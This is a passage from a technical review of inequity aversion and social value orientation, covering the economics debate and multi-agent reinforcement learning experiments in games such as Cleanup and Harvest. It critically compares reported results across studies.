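Fehr and Schmidt reply that they never claimed to have found the only possible distribution. In 1999 they had called their test "rather crude" and suggested new experiments that would test the theory properly. Their reply describes the original paper fairly, but it also amounts to conceding that the numbers illustrate the theory more than they support it.

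Binmore and Shaked also accuse Fehr and Schmidt of changing the weights to suit new data. In three later papers on contracts, Fehr and co-authors used just two types, 60% selfish and 40% with an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt answer that they used the same two types in all three papers, and that solving those games with four types would have been very tedious. But the simplification changes the predictions. In an ultimatum game with these two types, 60% of responders accept anything and the rest reject any offer below 40% of the sum. A selfish proposer can then expect to keep 60% of the sum on average by offering either almost nothing or 40%, and so has no reason to avoid the very low offers that real proposers hardly ever make.

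In one of the contract experiments, the two-type model predicted an average wage of 15.0 and an average effort of 5.4, and the observed averages were 15.0 and 5.2. Its prediction for bonuses was less accurate, at 6.2 when employers paid 10.4. Fehr and Schmidt say explicitly that they do not offer such results as evidence that inequity aversion exists as a motive. A model can predict the averages in a game roughly correctly even if the players have other motives, and designers who cite the theory as a description of human motives need the stronger claim that people are in fact averse to inequity.

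Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, defend the theory as a candidate to be tested, and they point to the many experiments in which people give up money to help or punish others. Much of their disagreement with Binmore and Shaked is about the effect of experience. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked say that rather less than half of inexperienced players defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, while about 90% do so after ten or so trials. They read this as evidence that people learn to play for money. Eckel and Gintis suggest that a taste for fairness may instead wear off with repetition, as a taste for chocolate cake would by the tenth slice. They also note that many people who move second cooperate once they are sure their partner has. The fall in cooperation also fits a third explanation, from Fehr and Schmidt's model: willing cooperators stop when they find free-riders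 in the group.

Experienced players are surely the more relevant comparison for trained agents, since agents play the same game repeatedly before anyone measures them. When players have no way to punish, the experienced ones cooperate least.

Both sides of this dispute agree that people care about more than money. Binmore and Shaked accept that social preferences and social norms are real, and they would explain fair behaviour by the norms people bring into the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt object that, without a theory of which norm applies when, this approach can fit any result. Their objection has merit, but it doesn't show that their own account of the motive is right.

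### Equality, total gains and the worst off

Suppose someone who will receive 6 in any case has to choose what two other people get:

| Option | The others get | Total for all three | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 and 2 | 22 | 2 |
| B | 10 and 5 | 21 | 5 |
| C | 6 and 4 | 16 | 4 |

A person who wants the largest total picks A, and one who cares most about the worst off picks B. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives penalties of 4α + 2β for A, 2α + 0.5β for B and β for C. An inequity-averse person whose α is at least as large as β therefore picks C, even though both of the other people get less under C than under B.

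Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in 2002, and Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel in 2004, ran experiments to distinguish between these motives. Many participants favoured raising total gains or helping the worst off over equality. According to Eckel and Gintis, Charness and Rabin's more general model, which combines several motives, fits a broad set of such choices better than inequity aversion does. In Engelmann and Strobel's deliberately extreme three-person choices, no theory explained more than a fraction of the variation. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model leaves out some motives, including the wish to raise the group's total.

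This makes the meta-analysis harder to interpret, because its estimates come from studies that assume the inequity aversion formula and then find the weights that fit best. If someone who is ahead pays to help someone who is behind, the fitted β will be positive, whether the motive was to equalise payoffs, raise the total or help the worse-off person. A positive β therefore doesn't favour an inequity aversion term over a weighted sum of rewards. The evidence for α is firmer. All four estimation studies that Eckel and Gintis compare found an α different from zero, but the results for β were less consistent. Among young and highly educated Dutch adults, β was not distinguishable from zero, although the Dutch sample as a whole had a larger β than Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

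People also respond to factors that the formulas leave out, such as how an offer came about and how large the sum is. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Sally Blount in which responders would accept less when a computer had generated the offer at random than when a person had chosen it, even though the inequality was the same. Responders treated offers from a third person with nothing to gain much like offers from the proposer, so the proposer's greed cannot be the whole explanation. The rejection threshold α / (1 + 2α) is a share of the sum, so it should be the same for ten dollars and for ten thousand. But in a Slovak experiment by Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth, rejections of offers below half fell from 26% to 14% as the stakes rose to about three months' wages. In a later study with far higher stakes and instructions that nudged proposers towards low offers, responders rejected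 only one offer in 24.

The formula also fits poorly with results from the dictator game, in which the recipient has no say. Someone with a constant β should give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, but many people give an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that, for some people, each extra unit of advantage is more unpleasant as the gap widens. Cooper and Kagel conclude from their survey that no single model explains all the results and that a tractable one that does is unlikely to appear soon.

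### Measuring social value orientation

Psychologists measure social value orientation by having people choose between ways of dividing money or points between themselves and a stranger, who cannot respond. The simplest test offers three options at a time, such as 480 points each; 540 for oneself and 280 for the other; or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Psychologists classify people who choose consistently as prosocial, individualistic or competitive.

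The ring measure expresses a person's social value orientation (SVO) as an angle. It uses 24 points spaced evenly around a circle, with the participant's own payoff on the horizontal axis and another person's on the vertical. The participant makes 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points, such as 15 for themselves and nothing for the other person, or 14.50 for themselves and 3.90 for the other. Adding the chosen points as vectors gives an arrow whose direction is the participant's SVO.

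The slider measure, which Ryan Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only six questions. Each offers nine splits along a line, for example from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse. The angle is

arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50))

A person who ignores the other's payoff scores close to 0° on this measure. That score suits the weighted-sum version of SVO but not the penalty formula, where a target of 0° makes an agent mildly hostile.

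The six questions also do little to distinguish people who prefer equal splits from people who prefer the largest total. Someone who always picks the most equal split scores about 37°, and someone who always picks the largest total can score anywhere from 37° to 53°, depending on their answer to the one question where the total never changes. A designer who wants to base a 45° agent on prosocial people therefore has to decide which kind to copy. The slider measure has nine optional questions to tell the two kinds apart.

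*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation, which amounts to about 9% of the variation. The correlation was 0.39 when participants were not paid and 0.23 when they were, which suggests that part of the link appears only when cooperating costs participants no money. It was 0.29 in games where people contribute, as in Cleanup, and 0.22 in games where they hold back from taking, as in Harvest. SVO is thus a real but modest influence on people's behaviour, one among many, whereas an agent trained on an SVO term has only that term and its given payoff.

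### Fitting the weights to behaviour

One could estimate the weights from behaviour in the game at hand instead of borrowing them from other games. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) worked out when this is possible. They assume that each agent's effective payoff is its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others, where λ is its altruism. The observer sees only the agents' actions, not their rewards or λ. Someone who keeps cleaning the river may care about the others or may just like cleaning, and watching one fixed group may not be enough to tell which.

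Villin and Dimitrakakis's solution is to observe each agent in different groups. This distinguishes caring about others from enjoying the work, because only caring about others makes an agent act differently when the others want different things. They prove that if each agent appears in two groups whose behaviour differs enough, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every reward up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. The proof assumes that λ stays the same whoever the others are, and that the agents know one another's rewards and play a noisy form of equilibrium.

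In Villin and Dimitrakakis's tests on random three-player games, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with several groups and 0.35 with one, on a scale where guessing scores 1. Another of their methods had an error of 0.059 with one group but became less reliable with four players. They also inferred the rewards of three slightly spiteful cooks in a simulated kitchen and trained an AI partner to be altruistic towards them. When the rewards were inferred by an older method, which confuses the two motives, making the partner more altruistic did not help the cook beside it and sometimes hurt. All the subjects in these tests were simulated agents with the assumed kind of preference, so the results show that observers could measure altruism in people if people have that kind of preference.

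*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) used data from forty people in a brain scanner who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and rated their happiness along the way. The weight for guilt, 1.118, is the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Mehta and Shah then penalised learning agents by that weight times the partner's shortfall whenever an agent chose the lottery and the partner did badly. These agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the people. The figure was 39.8% with a weight of 1, 15% with a weight of 0.5, and 10.1% with no guilt.

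The match is less impressive than it looks. The calculation uses only the choices, outcomes and happiness ratings, and none of the brain images, although the paper's subtitle calls the reward "neurally grounded". The estimated weight has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from about −13 to 16. The weight is measured in points on a happiness scale from 0 to 100, but the agents' reward multiplies a loss of money by it. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would presumably have gambled nearly as often as agents without guilt. People may also choose the safe option simply because they dislike risk. Each figure for the agents comes from a single training run.

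*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison because its 120 participants played the agents' own game, Cleanup, in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much each of them had recently cleaned. In the other, the other players looked alike and people saw only their own record. Groups cleaned much more and earned more when players were identifiable, and cooperation largely broke down when they were anonymous.

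As Hughes and colleagues point out, neither inequity aversion nor SVO predicts this. Both terms depend on how rewards are distributed, not on the other players' identities, so an agent trained on them should clean just as much among strangers it cannot tell apart. They argue this from the form of the terms and did not train such agents for the comparison. The experiment also changed both the players' identities and the information about their cleaning, so it doesn't show which one people need in order to cooperate. Still, a fixed dislike of unequal rewards cannot explain why the same kind of people cooperated in one condition and mostly failed to in the other.

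The agents that did reproduce the effect had a reward for reputation. It has the same shape as inequity aversion but compares amounts of cleaning instead of rewards, with a weight between 2.4 and 3.0 for doing less than the group average and between 0.16 and 0.20 for doing more. This builds in a different moral idea, that each agent should do a fair share of the work, and it requires the designer to specify that cleaning is the work that counts. The fit is not evidence that people have this motive, since other mechanisms might produce the same pattern, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge.

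Both the people and the reputation agents took turns cleaning, and groups that took turns more earned more. An inequity aversion term with a short memory penalises long turns, so it would discourage this arrangement.

Even a perfect fit to the data would not establish which outcome counts as equitable. Fehr and Schmidt chose equal payoffs because laboratory subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles at random. Elsewhere, they say, the right standard depends on the social setting and is an empirical matter. The standard shifts even within the laboratory. Eckel and Gintis cite experiments in which proposers offer less after earning their position and dictators give more to a recipient who seems deserving. Fehr and Charness (2024) likewise report in a review that merit, luck and equality of opportunity all affect how people want to divide things. Agents in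 Cleanup do not stay equals for long, because some clean while others eat, so Fehr and Schmidt's reason for choosing equal payoffs does not apply to them.

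## Training experiments with inequity-averse agents

It is hard to infer people's motives from their behaviour, but a designer can give a learning agent a motive and observe how it behaves. Hughes and colleagues did this for inequity aversion in 2018. They trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with the A3C algorithm, in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than estimated. Twenty-four copies of each agent played separate copies of the game at once, which sped up training.

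The baseline agents learned only from the games' payoffs. The inequity-averse agents used the same algorithm in the same games, with the social term added to their reward. Of the weights tested, an α of 5 and a β of 0.05 gave the strongest results. Hughes and colleagues report results separately for guilty agents, which are averse to being ahead, and envious agents, which are averse to being behind.

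They also checked the term in three small games, each with two agents in separate rooms. In the first, the left agent has all the apples and can press a button that sends its uneaten ones to the other room. In the second, the left agent has twice as many apples as the right agent and can add some to the right room without losing anything itself. In the third, the right agent has fewer apples and can destroy the left agent's. The baseline agents did not press the buttons, as expected. Guilty agents gave apples away, even when this reduced what they could eat. Envious agents destroyed apples and gained nothing by it, which is an example of the levelling-down problem.

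### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

In Cleanup, the baseline agents failed to keep the apples growing, and making agents envious did not help. Groups of five guilty agents earned a much higher collective return, with two of the five consistently cleaning large amounts of waste.

Guilt directly affects the agent that is doing well, which can reduce its penalty by cleaning so that the others have more to eat. Hughes and colleagues think agents learn this quickly by trial and error. Their account does not fully explain why the two cleaners cleaned, because an agent averse only to being ahead has no penalty once it falls behind and is then as selfish as the baseline. Presumably the cleaners also ate enough to be ahead of somebody some of the time.

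Envy works indirectly, by giving agents a reason to use the fining beam. Suppose an agent with α = 5 is 4 behind one rival in smoothed reward and well ahead of the other three. Envy reduces its reward by 5 on every step. If it hits the rival with the beam, it loses 1, but the rival drops to 45 below it and the envy penalty disappears. A selfish agent would also lose 1 but gain nothing at that moment, so it leaves punishment to others.

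In Harvest, giving all five agents guilt brought only a small improvement, but envy brought a large one, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others for overharvesting, and the orchard lasted. The orchard's survival was a side effect of the fines, which left the envious agent better off by reducing the reward of agents ahead of it.

Each hit takes 51 from the collective return, the value of 51 apples. The envious groups ate far more apples than the baseline, but fines cancelled much of the gain, and Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient". Counting only apples would therefore make these groups look much more successful than counting reward.

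The difference between the games makes sense in hindsight. In Harvest, an agent has to stop taking too many apples, and it can be fined while it is taking them. Fining an agent for eating in Cleanup doesn't make it any more attractive to go and clean the river. Guilt works less well in Harvest because who is ahead depends on where apples are growing, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a noisy guide to whether an agent is taking too much.

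### The delay test

Selfish learners fail partly because the consequences of their actions arrive too late for them to learn the connection. Hughes and colleagues suggest that inequity aversion helps by acting as an "early warning system". An agent that takes too much soon has more reward than the others, so it is penalized close to the time of the action, even if the orchard dies several hundred steps later.

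The experiments tested this idea by delaying the social term. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer raised the number of apples eaten in Harvest. Discounting aside, an agent that could trace any reward back to its cause would still have learned to avoid the late penalty. These agents did not, which suggests that the term works partly as a learning aid.

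Adding a term to an agent's reward changes the size and spread of its rewards, and this alone can affect learning. Mohamed and colleagues included a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about other agents. In Harvest, these agents earned 302 as a group, compared with 211 for plain selfish agents. The 2018 experiment had no such control, but its delayed term was about as large as its prompt one, so size cannot be the whole reason the prompt term worked.

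It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from helping agents learn. A late penalty loses its value as a warning, but it also punishes whatever the agent is doing when it arrives. For example, an agent might be penalised at the river for apples it ate earlier. The test therefore shows that a badly timed term fails, but not that good timing is what makes the term succeed.

A cleaner test would use potential-based shaping, an added reward that can speed up learning without changing which policies are best. Inequity aversion is different, because a social preference is "meant to change which policies are optimal", as Mohamed and colleagues put it. If a shaping reward with similar timing produced the same cooperation, the agents would have needed help learning what was in their own interest, and fairness would have little to do with it. This is unlikely to fully explain cooperation in Cleanup,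 because some agent has to accept the worse job, and a learning aid alone gives no agent a reason to.

### The short-term payoff argument

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why the term helps. Over a short horizon, a defector gets d and a cooperator gets c, with d > c, whatever the others do. Let s be the share of a large group that cooperates. The average payoff is then d − s(d − c), so a defector is ahead of the average by s(d − c), and guilt reduces its effective payoff to

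d − βs(d − c)

A cooperator is ahead of nobody and still gets c. Cooperating is therefore better once βs exceeds 1, or in other words once the share of cooperators exceeds 1/β. (The appendix swaps the usual letters and writes α for guilt.)

The appendix requires only that the weight β be positive, but if β is 1 or less, defecting is at least as good as cooperating even when everyone else cooperates. A β of 0.05 would therefore be too small without smoothing. At the likely rate of decay, smoothing makes it act like a β of 2, which lowers the threshold for cooperation to half the group.

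For envy, the argument has to include the fines. The effective payoffs become

cooperator: c − b_C(1 − s)(d − c)

defector: d − b_D(1 − s)(d − c)

where b_C and b_D set how much each kind of agent loses, and b_D is larger because the fines fall mainly on defectors. Cooperating is better as long as (b_D − b_C)(1 − s) is above 1. If b_D is 3 more than b_C, that holds until two-thirds of the group cooperate, and the group should settle there.

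Guilt can sustain cooperation only once enough agents are cooperating, while envy can start it when there is none but does not bring in every agent. This fits the training runs, in which guilt worked only when most of the group had it, whereas one envious agent was enough.

However, the argument for envy depends on fines hitting defectors harder, which it mostly assumes rather than explains. Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons why fines might do so. In Harvest, agents that keep away from the policing agent may also be leaving apples alone, and agents that police may avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. They add that guilt helps only if agents happen to cooperate early in training, as in Cleanup, and envy only if they start by defecting, as in Harvest. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they proposed it to explain results they already had from two games.

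### Joint reward and the origin of the term

Hughes and colleagues left out joint reward as a baseline, objecting that it "assumes away the problem" of how altruism emerges. They also had practical reasons: joint reward gives agents credit for outcomes they had no part in, which gets worse as the group grows, and the group's total reward may not be available in realistic settings.

Training on the joint reward is sometimes difficult in practice. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, used it to train seven agents in a version of Cleanup with episodes of only 100 steps. The group ate about 40 apples, nearly all of them going to two agents. It ate about 120 when trained on the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected returns, which gives more weight to whoever has least. But joint reward worked well in the SocialJax version of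 Cleanup. In two-agent games, Wei and colleagues found that it did better than inequity aversion, with 180 against 140 per episode in Cleanup and 580 against 430 in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues (2018) didn't include this baseline, which would have helped show how best to obtain cooperation, though they did use a small group reward to produce the cooperators for their Schelling diagram of Cleanup.

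Their objection of principle also partly applies to their own term. If the problem is how individuals come to care about what others receive, inequity aversion assumes it away too, since every inequity-averse agent has that concern from the first step of training. It assumes less about what the group will do. The formula contains nothing specific to either game, so the agents had to find the policies themselves, which were cleaning in one game and policing in the other. It is debatable how much of a discovery the policing was, since the beam takes 1 from the agent that fires it and 50 from its target, and α makes firing it worthwhile.

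Hughes and colleagues say they aim to learn which individual biases promote cooperation in groups, and their design suits that aim. Agents that differ only in the inequity-aversion term behave differently, so the term caused the difference. The design cannot show where such a bias comes from, because no agent could acquire or lose it during training. The sweep over weights adds to this problem because it shows that some weights produce cooperation, but not whether anything other than a researcher seeking cooperation would have picked them. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether inequity aversion would emerge if agents evolved, a question that later work on evolved rewards took up.

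The paper also acknowledges the method's limits. Guilty agents are "quite exploitable", as shown by the need for a whole group of them. The designer must also choose the mix of guilty, envious and selfish agents, and this choice matters most in games where the agents' positions differ. The agents rely on past outcomes instead of predictions, which is a known problem in environments where chance plays a large part.

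### Inequity aversion as a baseline

By 2025, inequity aversion had become a baseline for newer methods. The most careful of these comparisons is by Mohamed and colleagues, who rebuilt the 2018 agent with smoothed rewards and a newer learning algorithm, PPO. They tuned the weights on three runs and then trained eight new runs. The last column of the table shows results for their purely benevolent agents. All figures are collective returns per episode.

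| Game and group size | Given payoff only | Inequity aversion | Others' average added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 3 agents | 373 | 820 | 1,010 |
| Cleanup, 5 agents | 248 | 964 | 1,530 |
| Cleanup, 7 agents | 313 | 345 | 2,609 |
| Harvest, 7 agents | 211 | −1,935 | 657 |

The five-agent result in Cleanup confirms the original finding fairly well. Inequity aversion nearly quadrupled the return, and the two poorest agents did at least 71% of the cleaning, much like the two cleaners in the 2018 experiment. Tuning set the envy weight α to 0 in the groups of three and seven, which also supports the earlier finding that envy doesn't help in this game. Simple benevolence produced more apples, but at all three group sizes it left the poorest agent with nothing. Under inequity aversion, the poorest of five agents got 96, about half an equal share.

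With seven agents, the advantage over selfish learning is within the margin of error. The same happened in Escape Room, a game where some agents have to take a penalty for pulling a lever so that others can leave. Inequity-averse agents reached the best possible return of 17 in a group of five, but only 3.8 out of a possible 45 in a group of ten. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that returns fall because each agent in a larger group has more others to be behind, but say they have not tested this. That can't be the reason in Cleanup, where α is 0 and agents get no penalty for being behind.

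The Harvest figure combines two different failures. The reported mean and margin of error fit only if one run out of eight lost about 15,500, almost certainly in fines, while the other seven ended near zero. In most runs, then, the agents stopped harvesting, and in one they kept fining each other. Neither outcome resembles the 2018 result, in which agents policed the orchard. The group size, map and algorithm all differed from 2018, so it is hard to say which of them made envy so much more destructive, but the earlier result now looks fragile.

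Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Inequity-averse pairs earned 140 per episode, compared with 120 for selfish pairs and 310 for pairs with the combined preference for altruism and fairness. In Harvest, inequity-averse pairs earned 430, selfish pairs 490, and pairs with the combined preference 720. The Cleanup runs also show that an agent can satisfy an aversion to inequality without contributing anything. Inequity-averse pairs divided the apples more equally than selfish pairs but cleaned no more. The agent in the orchard mostly just left some apples for the one at the river.

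Inequity-averse agents did worse still as a baseline in Kim and Sycara's *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), where each game had four agents and some started closer to the apples than others. They failed to learn Cleanup and learned Harvest only slightly. Demir and colleagues likewise found that when apples in Harvest were worth more to some agents than to others, the standard inequity-aversion term did worse than a version corrected for differences between agents.

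Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's, so poor results for the rival's method deserve some suspicion. Kim and Sycara do not give the weights they used, and they write the formula with rewards from a single step. Wei and colleagues describe a comparison with rewards at the previous step. If neither team smoothed the rewards, both tested an agent much weaker than the 2018 one, because a small β has almost no effect without smoothing.

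Even so, Kim and Sycara's inequity-averse agents had an equality score of 0.91 in Harvest, the highest of the seven methods compared, but their returns were among the lowest. They did well by the standard written into their reward, which concerns only the gaps between agents.

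## Training experiments with social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) puts an agent's concern for others on a single scale, so a designer can raise that concern gradually and give each agent in a group a different setting. McKee and colleagues did both in 2020. They used the penalty form of SVO, in which an agent loses reward when the split of rewards between itself and the others departs from its target angle. The program compared smoothed rewards, as in the inequity aversion experiments.

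### Thirty agents, five at a time

Hughes and colleagues trained their agents in fixed groups. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so no agent could rely on familiar partners. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four with every agent at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, 16 for each mean angle of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. The angles in each mixed population came from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

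The researchers tuned the penalty's strength, w, on uniform populations of 20 altruists (90°). They chose 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup, and used the same values for every other population.

| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
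| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Mixed populations with means of 15° and 30° did about as badly as selfish ones. The equality scores of the populations that earned almost nothing in Cleanup are barely informative. At a mean of 60°, the standard deviation of the Cleanup return (335) is larger than the return itself, so some of those populations presumably learned to keep the river clean and others did not.

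The altruists' equality score in HarvestPatch was surprisingly low, at 0.29. When some agents share all the apples equally and the rest get none, the score equals the fraction of agents that eat. A population of 30 would therefore score about 0.29 if nine agents shared all the apples equally.

### Why altruists end up unequal

An agent with a target of 90° meets it only when it has nothing and the others have something. The agents in a group can't all meet this target at once, because at least one must eat for the others to meet it. If one of five such agents eats everything, it is 90° off target and the other four are exactly on target. If all five eat equally, each is 45° off, for a total of 225°. The total deviation is therefore smallest when one agent eats everything.

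McKee and colleagues describe the few eaters as accepting the "burden" of being selfish, against their own preferences, but the burden is small. With angles in radians, an agent that is 90° off target in HarvestPatch loses 0.31 reward per step, or 314 over an episode. An agent that eats more than 314 apples gains more than it loses, and these groups collected 1,553. The eaters may well have had the highest effective payoffs in the group.

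Kelley and Thibaut noticed something similar in a number of two-person games in 1978. If one player is already acting for the other's benefit, the second does better to follow the given payoffs than to return the favour.

Specialists of this kind also do badly when their group changes, because they play the same role in every group. If nine of 30 agents are eaters, about one in seven random groups of five will contain no eater.

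Rewarding agents for the sum of everyone's returns can also produce specialists, but for a different reason. The sum is the same whoever eats the apples, so the reward does not penalize two agents for taking nearly all of them, as happened when Xu and colleagues trained seven agents this way. Their alternative, the sum of the logarithms of expected returns, worked best when each agent gave every other agent 0.7 times the weight it gave itself. When agents gave everyone full weight, the group ate the fewest apples and divided them least equally.

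### Whether mixing is what helped

McKee and colleagues think mixed populations do better because their members differ from the start. An agent with a target of 60° can eat while staying fairly close to it, while one with a target of 90° cleans, and neither has to settle into a fixed role to decide who does which. Agents also meet more varied partners, which should teach them policies that work in more than one kind of group.

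The experiment cannot establish this because it included no uniform population at 75°. The best mixed populations differ from the uniform altruists in both spread and average angle. Only the 45° average appears in both halves of the table, and mixing made little difference there: 764 against 666 in HarvestPatch, where the mixed populations' standard deviation was 236, and 6 against 1 in Cleanup.

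A lower target angle could reduce inequality even if every agent has the same target. If all five agents have a target of 75°, equal shares leave them 150° off target in total, only slightly more than the 135° when a single agent eats. Below about 73°, equal shares have the smaller total. Agents don't minimise the group's total, so it is only a rough guide to how far their preferences conflict, but it suggests that much of the altruists' trouble comes from having a target of exactly 90°.

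The results on the spread of angles are also weak. Among mixed populations with a high average angle in HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median return. McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of spread in Cleanup, where the mixed populations did very well.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers found that more varied behaviour did not by itself raise rewards. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) measured how often two agents from the same population would act differently in the same situation. In HarvestPatch, populations of four agents with targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° scored 0.37, compared with 0.30 for four agents at 45° and 0.30 for four with no social term, so different targets did produce more varied behaviour. But when the researchers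 instead increased variety by training larger populations of agents with no social term, the score rose from 0 to 0.49 and rewards did not improve.

### How the successful groups cooperated

McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, with a mean angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes to find out what the agents had learned. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch. They also kept further away from other agents, which protects the orchard because several agents harvesting together can empty a patch quickly.

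In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more waste. If the reported slope is per degree, as its size suggests, an agent 15° above another cleaned about 25 more units per episode. Agents with higher angles also left for the river earlier, when more apples were still in view. The difference was small, about 0.4 of an apple for the same 15°, but it remained after McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent made the trip. Leaving earlier helps because cleaning can begin before the orchard runs out of apples.

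The SVO formula contains nothing about patches, distances or rivers, so the agents learned these habits themselves. It is less surprising that agents with higher angles cooperate more, since the designer gave them a stronger reason to. Most agents still ended up with a more selfish split than their target, presumably because each apple also gives a reward of 1. Each game is represented by one population, picked from those that did well, so less successful populations may have had some of the same habits.

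### Equal shares and the choice of measure

The 45° target represents equal shares, and populations with this target collected about one apple per episode in Cleanup. This may be partly because five agents with nothing already meet the target, if the program treats that state as an equal split, while the first apple brings all five the lasting penalty described earlier. An agent that cleans so that others can eat also moves itself further from 45°.

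The same 45° target did well in Coins, a two-player game in which each coin matches one player's colour. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, found that selfish pairs took every coin and had a collective return of about zero, while 45° pairs learned to leave each other's coins alone. Taking the other player's coin creates a gap of 3 between their rewards, so a preference for equal shares gives agents a reason to stop. That is enough in Coins, where there are rewards to divide from the start, but in Cleanup somebody has to produce the apples first.

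People who played Coins with these agents preferred the 45° ones. They also preferred a selfish agent that acted at random half the time to one that played competently, perhaps because the competent one took more of their coins. Their impressions of an agent's warmth and competence predicted their choices even after accounting for the scores.

Guo and colleagues later tested the penalty formula in nine games, giving every agent the same angle. The collective returns for four of the games are below. In Gift Refinement, agents gain most if they give tokens to others and trust them to do the same.

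| Game | 0° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Open Harvest | 80 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

The pattern in Cleanup is the same as in the 2020 experiment, and the result at 67.5° confirms that a uniform group below 90° can succeed. But Guo and colleagues, as in the 2020 experiment, chose the w that worked best at 90° and kept it for the other angles. Both experiments therefore tested equal shares (45°) with a w tuned for altruists, and tuning w at 45° might have produced a better result.

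The altruists were not especially efficient either. In open Harvest they left about 38 apples and earned 255, while agents trained on the group's joint reward left 24 and earned 420. Guo and colleagues suggest that altruists avoid picking apples so that others can have them. If every agent does this, some apples go unused.

All of these comparisons rank orientations by total return, and in the 2020 experiment the ranking depends heavily on that choice. In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists have the highest collective return but the lowest equality score, while the uniform 45° populations have the highest equality score. The economist Amartya Sen proposed combining income and equality by multiplying average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. Applying his formula to the average figures in HarvestPatch puts the mixed 75° populations first among the eight kinds of population, with 888, and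 the altruists last, with 450.

McKee and colleagues switched to the median return after seeing that a high total could hide a lot of inequality. Mixed populations had higher medians than uniform ones, at 27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup. These figures are low, apparently because they spread each group's return over all 30 agents. The selfish and 45° populations in HarvestPatch shared almost equally, so their medians should be close to their averages of 20 and 22. Given the uniform figure of 15.8, that would imply a median of only about 6 for the altruists, whose average was 52.

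The median can also hide inequality. If three agents eat 100 apples each while two clean and eat none, the median is 100. If all five share the same 300 apples equally, it is 60. The cleaners' hunger doesn't affect the median as long as they are in the minority. Ranking groups by total return assumes that an apple is equally good whoever eats it, while ranking them by equality score assumes that gaps matter however little there is to share. Training runs can't settle which assumption is right, so the scoring involves moral assumptions as well as the reward.

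Even so, group outcomes could differ from the preferences the agents were given. In Cleanup, the mixed 75° populations had the highest return and an equality score of 0.87, although hardly any of their members can have aimed for equal shares (a target near 45°). Each agent aimed to have less than the others, yet they ended up with nearly equal shares of a large harvest. Populations that did aim for equal shares harvested almost nothing.

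### Mixed orientations as training partners

Training with a varied population might also help prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using the weighted-sum form of SVO without smoothing. In three of their four games, two players move around a map collecting green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs from a Stag Hunt, Chicken or Prisoner's Dilemma table, based on the mix of tokens each is carrying. The fourth game has five players and several kinds of mushroom, which reward the eater, everybody or only the other players.

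For each two-player game, they trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. A negative angle means an agent gains when the other loses. The mushroom game had a fifth agent at 90°. In all four games, agents with no social term behaved much like one another, while the SVO agents ranged from mostly selfish to mostly cooperative.

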